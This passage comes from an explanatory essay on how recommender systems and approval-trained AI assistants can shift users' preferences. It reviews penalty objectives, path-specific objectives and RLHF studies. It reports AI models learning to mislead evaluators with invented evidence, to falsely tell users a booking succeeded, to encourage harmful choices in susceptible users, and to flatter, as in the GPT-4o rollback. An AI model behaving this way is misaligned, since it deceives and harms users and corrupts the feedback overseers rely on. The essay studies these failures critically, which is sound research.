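$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user chooses at step $t$ under the policy $\pi$, $u_t^{\pi}$ is the user's preferences under that policy, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the baseline preferences.

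The woman came to value prank videos at 5 instead of 1, so each one she watches adds 4 to the distance from the first baseline. If a year of random videos would have raised that value to 3 anyway, each prank video she watches adds 2 to the distance from the second baseline.

The formula counts preference changes only for items the user chooses. If the woman has also come to dislike documentaries but never watches one, that change adds nothing. Unlike a true distance, the result can be negative, because the user might have valued the chosen items more under the baseline preferences.

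### Turning the distance into a penalty

The penalized objective is engagement minus a multiple of each distance, with weights $\nu_1$ for the initial preferences $u_0$ and $\nu_2$ for the random baseline $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. Write $\hat r_t(u)$ for the value of the item chosen at step $t$ according to preferences $u$. Since each distance is a difference between two such values, the objective simplifies to

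$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi}) + \nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\right]$$

If both weights are one third, the system maximizes the plain sum of the three valuations. Carroll and colleagues use equal weights and describe the sum as a way to hedge between several reasonable definitions of value.

A penalty of this kind puts a price on a shift without forbidding it. Suppose a feed of documentaries would leave the woman's original tastes unchanged, and that a year of random videos would have left her valuing documentaries at 2. The two feeds then compare as follows, per video:

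| | Her preferences under that feed | Her initial preferences | Her preferences after random videos | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank videos | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Documentaries | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

The prank feed still wins. If the designers doubled the weight on her initial preferences, documentaries would win by 11 to 10. The designers could not determine the right weight from any data. The comparison also assumes that a 5 under her new preferences and a 3 under her initial ones are on the same scale.

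### What the penalty did in simulation

Carroll and colleagues trained four policies on the simulated users described in the previous section. This table shows the total value of the items users chose, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories. The sums are slightly off because of rounding.

| Policy | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By the random baseline | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
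| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy without a penalty got the most engagement, but its users would originally have found the items worthless. Adding the penalty largely prevented this and reduced engagement by about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree, since a gain in watch time of about half a percent was large enough for Kuaishou's engineers to publish.

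The loss is smaller compared with a traditional myopic policy. The penalized long-horizon policy got only about 8 percent less engagement than the unpenalized myopic policy and did much better by both baselines. Penalizing the myopic policy increased its engagement, but that may be luck, since a myopic system pursues the penalized objective only one step at a time, and Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting behavior as somewhat arbitrary.

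The last row also shows that the penalty can overshoot, producing a feed that on average suits users' initial preferences better than their current ones. The items users chose were worth 6.21 by their initial preferences but only 5.28 by their current ones, so the "distance" from the initial preferences was −0.93.

The simulation can't test whether preference shifts explain the agreement between engagement and satisfaction on real platforms, because it assumes that agreement. It defines engagement as the value of the chosen item under the user's current preferences. The simulated users never watch something they don't value just because it plays automatically.

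The simulation illustrates why a company might never adopt the penalty. If the simulated users answered a satisfaction survey honestly, their answers would average 7.49 under the unpenalized policy and 5.28 under the penalized one. A company that compared the two policies would find both engagement and satisfaction higher under the unpenalized policy, and would launch it even though it had changed users' preferences more.

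### Results with learned user models

A real company couldn't train a policy on its users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the long-horizon experiment with users simulated by their learned model. They then tested the policies on the original simulated users. The penalized policy scored 15.52 in total and the unpenalized one 3.36. The penalty worked almost as well as it had with perfect knowledge of users' preferences.

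The learned model was less reliable at measuring how much harm a policy did. It estimated the value of the unpenalized policy's items, by the random baseline, at 1.48, when the true value was −1.83. It estimated the distance from that baseline at 5.0, when the true distance was 8.2. A company using the model would have noticed the problem but underestimated the distance by about 40 percent.

The model clearly separated penalized from unpenalized policies, whether the researchers trained those policies on true or learned users. It ranked the two penalized policies in the wrong order, but their true scores were close. A real company would probably have less data from random feeds than the researchers did, and so less evidence about where the random baseline lies.

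### Learning and growth

The penalty can discourage changes that people would welcome. The man who discovered woodworking might never have seen enough of it in a random feed to find out that he liked it. If the model can't distinguish discovery from a change in taste, every woodworking video he enjoys counts as a departure from the baseline. The same penalty would apply to a music service that gradually introduced a listener to opera.

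The term for initial preferences can even reward a recommender for keeping people's tastes from changing. Users choose from the feed according to their current preferences, so this term is highest when they keep choosing what they liked at the start. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system optimized for this term alone would act to prevent preference shifts. Designers could add learning to like opera to the list of safe shifts, but they would then be deciding which tastes are worth acquiring.

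### Eight answers to the question of whose preferences count

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues asked more generally which version of a person should judge what an AI system does. They assumed that the designer knows how the person would evaluate every action in every cognitive state. Any remaining problems therefore can't come from poor estimates. They compared eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
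|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system can gain by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The system can lock in early preferences, and can still gain from influence |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | The system gets no credit for helping the person do better than that, and can still gain from influence |
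| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their evaluations develop | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | The system is less capable, and some influence pays immediately |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer picks | The designer has to justify the choice, and the system can still push the person away from that version |
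| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | The system may be able to do nothing at all |

The 2022 penalty mixes the real-time, initial and natural-shifts objectives, so it can inherit problems from all of them.

A system can have an incentive to influence a person even when it is judged only by that person's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he was living as a poet, he would hate it.

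The best policy by Derek's initial preferences is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would score every step at −10 once he lived that life. The system is rewarded for the career, and his change in preferences is a side effect that adds no reward. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result, because without the assistant Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet. The myopic objective also gives this result.

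Something similar could happen in a feed. Suppose a man wants to follow politics closely, but daily political videos make him sick of the subject. A recommender that judged its choices by his original wishes would keep showing him the videos. Carroll and colleagues regard the outcome for Derek as undesirable, even though he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, but they admit that such judgments are their own.

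The earlier clickbait example shows another weakness of baselines. Clickbait scored higher than an honest headline at first but lost the user's trust. If the system scores every step by the user's evaluations from before that loss of trust, it will give clickbait the same high score each time and never count the user's disappointment. A baseline that keeps changes in the user from affecting the system's objective also hides changes that are evidence of bad service.

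Initial preferences can also be the wrong ones to preserve. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, the initial-reward objective favors keeping him one. If he loses interest by chance, the best policy under that objective is to draw him back. Asking him again from time to time might not help, because the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist and he may give the same answer.

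Real-time reward avoids these problems by scoring each moment according to the person's preferences at that moment, but it can favor something the person doesn't want in any state. Suppose someone in an ordinary state scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they score being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. They would rather be left alone in either state. Over ten steps, leaving them alone earns 50, but influencing them nine times and then stopping earns 185, because they score everything higher once influenced.

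ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids comparing scores between versions of a person. It allows a policy $\pi$ only if every version $\theta$ the person could become would do at least as well with it as with a policy of doing nothing:

$$EU_{\theta}(\pi) \geq EU_{\theta}(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as that version judges it. From the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability.

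This works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. For Bob and Derek, the system can only do nothing, because their possible selves disagree about whether it should act at all.

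Doing nothing is also hard to define for a feed, because a feed has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing in their clickbait example, and call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

They also argue that no formula can settle every case, because the same mathematics can describe welcome and unwelcome influence. In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now but would be glad of it once she had more energy. Her case has the same structure as Bob's, so no general objective can lead the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone.

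### Removing the incentive to change people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the system's incentive to change people. They call part of the world *delicate* if designers can't easily specify what should happen to it and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. A user's preferences are a good example. Under their approach, the system chooses actions as if the delicate part were beyond its influence.

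When the system considers an action $a$, it estimates

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the total reward if the system takes $a$ and then follows its policy $\pi$, while the delicate state $\mathbf{Z}$ develops as it would have after some default action $\bar a$. The objective is *path-specific* because it counts an action's effects along some causal paths but not those that pass through the delicate state.

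Their simplest example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A path-specific agent calculates the value of the short path as if the person were still standing there, finds it worth nothing, and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent does take the short path, because its calculation starts from the current situation.

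For the woman's feed, this means a recommender would value a future prank video at 1 as long as she values it at 1 today. It would get no credit for the 5 she might give it after months of prank videos. But if her friends gave her a taste for pranks, the recommender could serve that taste, whereas the 2022 penalty would keep comparing her preferences with her original ones.

The penalty also gives the recommender an incentive to stop her tastes from changing, because it scores higher by her initial preferences if she keeps picking documentaries. A path-specific recommender is scored as if she would pick documentaries whatever it does to her tastes, so it gains nothing from changing or freezing them.

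The designer still needs a baseline for how preferences would develop by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating them under a trusted policy, applying a simple rule for how they usually change, or assuming that they stay fixed.

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three baselines in the simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues, where population-based training had rewarded recommenders for changing their readers. They changed the score that decides which recommenders get copied, calculating it as if readers' interests had followed the baseline. Interests then drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The simulated trusted policy, which recommended at random, worked slightly better than the other two baselines. The extra calculations added less than 15 percent to the training time.

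The drift still didn't stop. Readers in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so even a recommender that chose at random changed them. An accurate one changed them faster because it kept showing them the same topics. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are mild, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. In their example, the content that most interests a user is also radicalizing, so a recommender that shows people what interests them would radicalize this user without any incentive to do so.

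Path-specific objectives would therefore help if Russell is right that systems gain by changing people's preferences, but they would do little if extreme content simply gets more clicks.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political views may be fairly stable because people already hear arguments from many sides. The small effects in the experiments on Facebook and X are consistent with that, although those experiments didn't measure tastes in content.

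Experiments alone also can't measure the path-specific effect of an action beyond a single step, because that effect depends on how a person would respond to one set of recommendations if they had the preferences that another set would have produced. A company would need a simulation or strong assumptions to estimate the effect, and any errors in them would affect the estimate.

### Asking people which changes they want

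Ashton and Franklin object to all of these methods because none involves asking users how they feel about changing. Some people welcome what a recommender does to their tastes, and an analysis of causes can't identify those people. Ashton and Franklin argue that a system needs information about people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences.

Someone with a guilty pleasure may enjoy a kind of film but wish they didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, to avoid missing out on mushroom dishes. People also care about how their preferences change. They may be happy to acquire a taste by taking a course, but resent acquiring the same taste because a company wanted them to.

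Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let them confirm the inference or mark it as an anomaly.

It would be most useful to ask the woman in January. If she said then that she would be glad to develop a taste for prank videos, her 5 in December would be good news, but if she said she would hate to spend her evenings that way, it would be a reason for concern. By December, she may also have changed her mind about whether she wants that taste. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they concede that a recommender might learn to change them to get permission. Asking for consent also requires a reliable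 forecast of how each person will change.

In October 2026, Meta introduced controls that let Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see. According to Trattner, Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals, so it is unclear what happens when a user asks for less of something and then watches it anyway. Trattner argues that when a user pauses a topic, the pause should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately ends it.

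Such a rule would let a user's earlier instruction override their later clicks. It resembles the initial-reward objective in that respect, but it covers only one topic and the user can cancel it at any time, so it is much less likely to hold anyone to old preferences.

A complete reset of recommendations does not by itself undo changes in a user's tastes. Instagram lets users reset their recommendations, after which the system learns again from what they do. If the old feed has already changed someone's tastes, the new one will learn the changed tastes.

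### Limiting the size and speed of influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want. They propose a set of limits on that influence, which they also call meta-preferences, although theirs are constraints that designers place on a system. One of them, *bounded influence*, caps how far a policy $\pi$ may move someone from where a baseline policy $\pi_0$ would have taken them. The gap at time $t$ is

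$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences and $d$ is a measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \leq B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_\theta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t$$

A cap can stop a shift that a penalty would allow. With equal weights, the prank feed still scored better on the penalized objective because the woman came to enjoy it so much. Her preferences ended at $(1, 5)$ with the prank feed and $(2, 3)$ with random videos, a straight-line distance of about 2.2. If $\delta_{\max}$ were 2, the prank feed would be unacceptable however much she enjoyed it.

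The second limit caps $\Delta_\theta(t)$, the size of the gap between the two sets of preferences, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. A policy could produce the whole permitted gap in a single step. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

The first limit counts a lasting change again at every step, so a gap of 0.5 that lasts for 20 steps uses as much of the budget as a gap of 5 that lasts for two. That may be reasonable if lasting changes matter more, but the budget must then grow with the length of the period, or it will eventually rule out even tiny lasting changes.

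Averaging before measuring the gap can also hide preference shifts. Suppose a policy turns a centrist into a committed left-winger half the time and a committed right-winger the other half. The average is still a centrist, so the policy could pass both limits. Measuring the gap for each simulated history and then averaging the gaps would detect these shifts.

Another of their constraints requires that the person, looking back at the end, endorse what happened. By itself this would have the same flaw as the final-reward objective, since someone whom a system has thoroughly changed may endorse the change. It is more useful alongside a cap, which limits how far the system can go to produce that endorsement. A further constraint forbids the system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate, which would rule out changing their preferences by misleading them.

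Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of the limits and the choice of baseline, but argue that the baseline should depend on the setting. For an educational system, they suggest comparing students with what they would have become under a human tutor. This avoids treating all learning as undue influence, but someone still has to choose which tutor to use for the comparison.

They also acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person's preferences are already harmful, as with addiction. Suppose a man watches gambling videos every night and would keep doing so if the recommender left his tastes alone. A recommender that helped him lose interest would move him far from that baseline, so a strict cap on shifts from it would forbid this help.

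## AI systems trained on human approval

The question of whose preferences should set the standard also arises for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because companies train them partly on how people rate their replies. An assistant has more ways to please a user than a recommender does, including flattery and false reassurance, because it writes a new reply for each user instead of choosing among items that other people have made.

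### How approval training works

Approval training means training an AI system to produce outputs that people rate highly. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model trained to predict text and ask people which of its replies they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores higher.

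*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) separates three measures of a reply. $R^*$ measures what the developers actually want, such as a correct answer. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the rating a person gives with limited time and attention, and $R^{\text{train}}$ is an automatic estimate of that rating. Training directly increases only $R^{\text{train}}$. If $R^{\text{human}}$ doesn't rise with it, developers can discover the problem by reading a few replies. The problem is harder to discover when only $R^*$ fails to rise, because the replies probably look better to the developers too.

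Recommenders have rough equivalents in predicted survey answers, actual survey answers and the real benefit to the user. But a company that ranks mainly by engagement can run a survey as a separate check. Approval training targets the survey answer, so a high score is not independent evidence that the system serves people well.

### Rating a reply after reading it

People rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have changed their beliefs, feelings or desires. Carroll and colleagues therefore liken standard RLHF to the final-reward objective, which counts only the person's evaluation at the end.

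In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, a recommender loses 100 points the first time it shows them to him. If Bob instead gave his rating after that showing had changed him, the system would gain 100 points immediately. A short horizon therefore protects people less from a system trained on approval than from a recommender, because a single reply can both change the rater and earn the reward.

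Later ratings can also be better informed. A patient may resent a doctor's advice until she hears the reasons for it. But a high rating doesn't show whether a reply persuaded someone by giving good reasons, flattering them or leaving something out.

Some raters may have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct an answer on the spot from contextual cues, particularly when the question concerns values. In two collections of ratings, they found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. If ratings depend on such cues, training can raise the ratings by teaching the system to supply the right cues, which would be a reporting shift.

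### Training on simulated users

Many assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which give companies free ratings from users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what training on such ratings might do. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they used the best-rated conversations as examples of what to do and the worst-rated as examples of what to avoid.

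| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they already wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them |
| Booking travel | Good news about a booking, since they couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Later replies, if they had tried the risky thing and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks so that they would try it |
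| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | To agree with even extreme views |

The model had already received safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

Only the advice setting resembles Russell's argument about recommenders, because there the model gets better ratings later by changing the user's situation. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, since the harmful choice always turned out well for the user in the short term. In the other settings, the model went along with wishes and opinions the user already had, or concealed a fact.

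In the therapy setting, the researchers also varied how many users rewarded harmful encouragement. The text describing these users suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and continued to give everyone else sensible advice. It also learned to do this when the text didn't say the susceptible users were gullible.

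Simple arithmetic explains why a small minority is enough. Suppose 2 users in 100 reward encouragement and the other 98 reward sensible advice, with +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down:

| What the model does | Total score from 100 users |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | −96 |
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 96 |
| Encourages the 2 and advises the 98 | 100 |

Targeting the minority adds only 4 points, but it doesn't reduce approval from the other users. Training therefore favors treating the two groups differently if the model can tell them apart, however small the minority is, although the model may not learn to do this for a very rare group.

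A model usually has no information about the paid raters who will judge its replies, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, which makes their feedback easier to exploit. The damage is also hard to detect in average scores. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with users of whom 2 percent were susceptible scored about the same as before training.

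Williams and colleagues tried mixing in more safety training and using other models to filter out harmful conversations. These safeguards only partly helped, and sometimes the model learned a subtler way to get the same ratings.

The experiment is good evidence of how training on ratings like these affects a model, but the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They argue that the results matter if even a small minority of real people give such ratings, which is a fair point about the therapy setting, where they tested it. The experiment provides little evidence about gradual changes in what people want, because the conversations lasted only one or two steps. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the model behaved no worse.

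### Evaluators who became easier to mislead

Wen and colleagues used real evaluators. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, programming students had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a model was correct. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF:

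| Task and training reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

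Correctness barely improved in any of the three. If half of a model's answers are wrong, and the share of those wrong answers that people accept rises from 46.7 to 70.2 percent, overall approval rises by about 12 percentage points with no increase in correct answers.

After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and passed evaluators' tests more often. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become careless. They also still wanted correct answers, since the researchers paid them more for accurate judgments. Approval rose because evaluators more often believed that wrong outputs were correct.

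In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the original study's code. They found that in the question task, the software had cut passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to fewer than 500. For 86 to 88 percent of questions, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation.

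Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chat preferences, using a newer model, Llama 3.1, and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they restored the short passages, the newer model learned little. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen as reward rose, but that didn't happen with the newer model.

This is a serious objection to using the question results as evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a developer would normally make sure that the model could find the answer. The objection is weaker for programming, where the software cut off only about a third of the problems. The critics didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so the original results still suggest that people are easier to mislead when a model is trained on a reward that isn't checked against the facts. Carroll also cowrote the study of simulated users, and he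 and the other critics agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

Both 2024 studies used small models that are now old. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's replies got the top satisfaction rating. In one of the paper's benchmarks, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are technically true).

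Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tested a more recent reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. It was the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 360 prompts that invited an assistant to confirm a doubtful belief, make a moral judgment for the user or take over a personal decision, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers drew different numbers of these replies and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Drawing more replies gives the reward model more influence over which one is kept, but it didn't change the rate of problematic replies much. This reward model therefore didn't strongly favor such replies, but selecting by its scores wouldn't remove them either.

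### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Excessive agreement or flattery by an AI system is usually called "sycophancy".

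The update made several changes, including adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. Its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse.

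Suppose an honest reply scores 1 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback gets 20 percent of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.90 to 0.66. At 60 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.78 to 0.70. Changing the weights can therefore reverse which reply training rewards more, even if users' ratings stay the same.

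OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users. Such tests compare ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the results seemed to show that people liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive results. Treating agreement among the user measures as proof of benefit would have given the company false confidence.

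The update need not have changed what users wanted. It was available only briefly, and people often enjoy agreement from the start. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so we can't tell from its account how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people grow tired of, much as a longer horizon helps a recommender avoid clickbait. It would help less if months of flattery led people to want more of it, because their long-term satisfaction would then be high too.

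### How users rated risky conversations with Claude

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They used a language model to check the conversations for three risks. *Reality distortion* means the conversation could give the user false beliefs. *Value judgment distortion* means the user leaves moral judgments to the assistant, and *action distortion* means the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for instance by sending a partner a message the assistant wrote.

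Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

These estimates are rough, since even a few false alarms matter when an event is this rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent. It could also have missed some real cases. In tests, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one severity level of the human labels, but that doesn't establish how often it flagged harmless conversations as severe.

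To study approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of positive ratings in risky conversations with the average. They also looked for signs that the risk had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret about a message:

| Type of distortion | Positive ratings where the risk was moderate or severe | Positive ratings where there were signs of actual distortion |
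|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | Above average | Well below average |

The low ratings in the last column are only partly reassuring, because signs of actual value judgment or action distortion often included regret, so many of these users had already shown that they were unhappy. Someone who sent a damaging message and never mentioned it again wouldn't appear in that column. The researchers found no actual value judgment distortion in the 1.5 million conversations, so the rating for that type may be based on few cases.

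The reality row is more worrying because the classifier could detect actual distortion even when users showed no regret. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators after the assistant confirmed their suspicions, and in one group of these cases, most users still held their new beliefs. People whose beliefs had changed for the worse still gave good ratings.

However, users choose whether to rate a conversation. As with Google's satisfaction surveys, happier people may be more likely to respond, especially those who feel that the assistant has taken their side. The data also don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Many had asked for validation, and people who trust an assistant with personal decisions may rate it highly whatever it says. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could partly reflect a lasting human desire to defer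 to others.

### Experiments with flattering replies

Random assignment avoids that problem. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. When given Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

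The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either supported them or took the readers' view. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a more balanced assistant:

| Experiment | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair the relationship |
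|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with friendly or neutral wording | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

People trusted the flattering assistant more and were more willing to use it again. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, which covered the first and last experiments, participants also rated the quality of its replies about 9 percent higher. Reported satisfaction and intended use were therefore both higher for the flattering assistant, even though it had made people less willing to apologize or put things right.

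The experiments are good evidence that flattery changes judgments and wins approval, but a change in judgment explains the results without any change in preferences. Someone who values a friendship as much as ever has less reason to apologize if she now thinks she did nothing wrong. The preprint also found that flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which gave participants less reason to reconsider.

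The results don't show whether people gave high ratings because the reply had changed their minds or because they had enjoyed being agreed with from the start. Researchers could ask people who weren't involved in the conflict to rate both replies. If these people rated the balanced reply higher, that would suggest that personal involvement raises the ratings of flattery. To tell whether the reply had changed participants' minds, researchers would also need to ask them before the conversation what kind of advice they wanted.

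### Wanting more and liking less

Repeated conversations might change what people want as well as what they believe. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". A more relationship-seeking model was warmer, disclosed more about itself and claimed to have feelings. They randomly assigned each participant one version for the full four weeks.

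After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as people came to like the relationship-seeking versions less and the relationship-avoiding ones more. A developer who trained on first impressions would therefore overestimate how engaging people find relationship-seeking behavior after a month of use.

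The difference in perceived helpfulness between the warm and cool versions stayed about the same all month. A general shift in people's rating standards should have affected that difference too, so the change in how engaging people found the versions looks more like fading novelty or a real change in taste.

Meanwhile, people grew more attached, as measured by weekly reports of how sad they felt when conversations ended. This sadness increased in every group, but faster with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end of the month, people who had used those versions were also more interested in seeking AI companionship, by about 6 points out of 100, after the researchers adjusted for initial interest. In a second trial, where 1,506 people had only one conversation each, the type of model made no significant difference to this interest a month later.

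This evidence comes closest to showing that an assistant can change what people want. But some participants may have learned that AI companionship was available and more enjoyable than they had expected, which would be a discovery rather than a change in their preferences. Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting, and it rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model.

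Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their answers changed over the month:

| | Liked the AI more | Liked the AI less |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it more | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanted it less | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers treat the 23.0 percent of people who wanted the AI more but liked it less as showing signs of dependency. Overall, about 68 percent wanted the AI more and 41 percent liked it less. If the two changes were unrelated, 28 percent would have shown both. The actual share was lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together.

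The comparison between the randomized groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the dependency pattern. The relationship-seeking versions therefore raised the rate by about 4 percentage points and don't account for the whole 23 percent. Using them for a month had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

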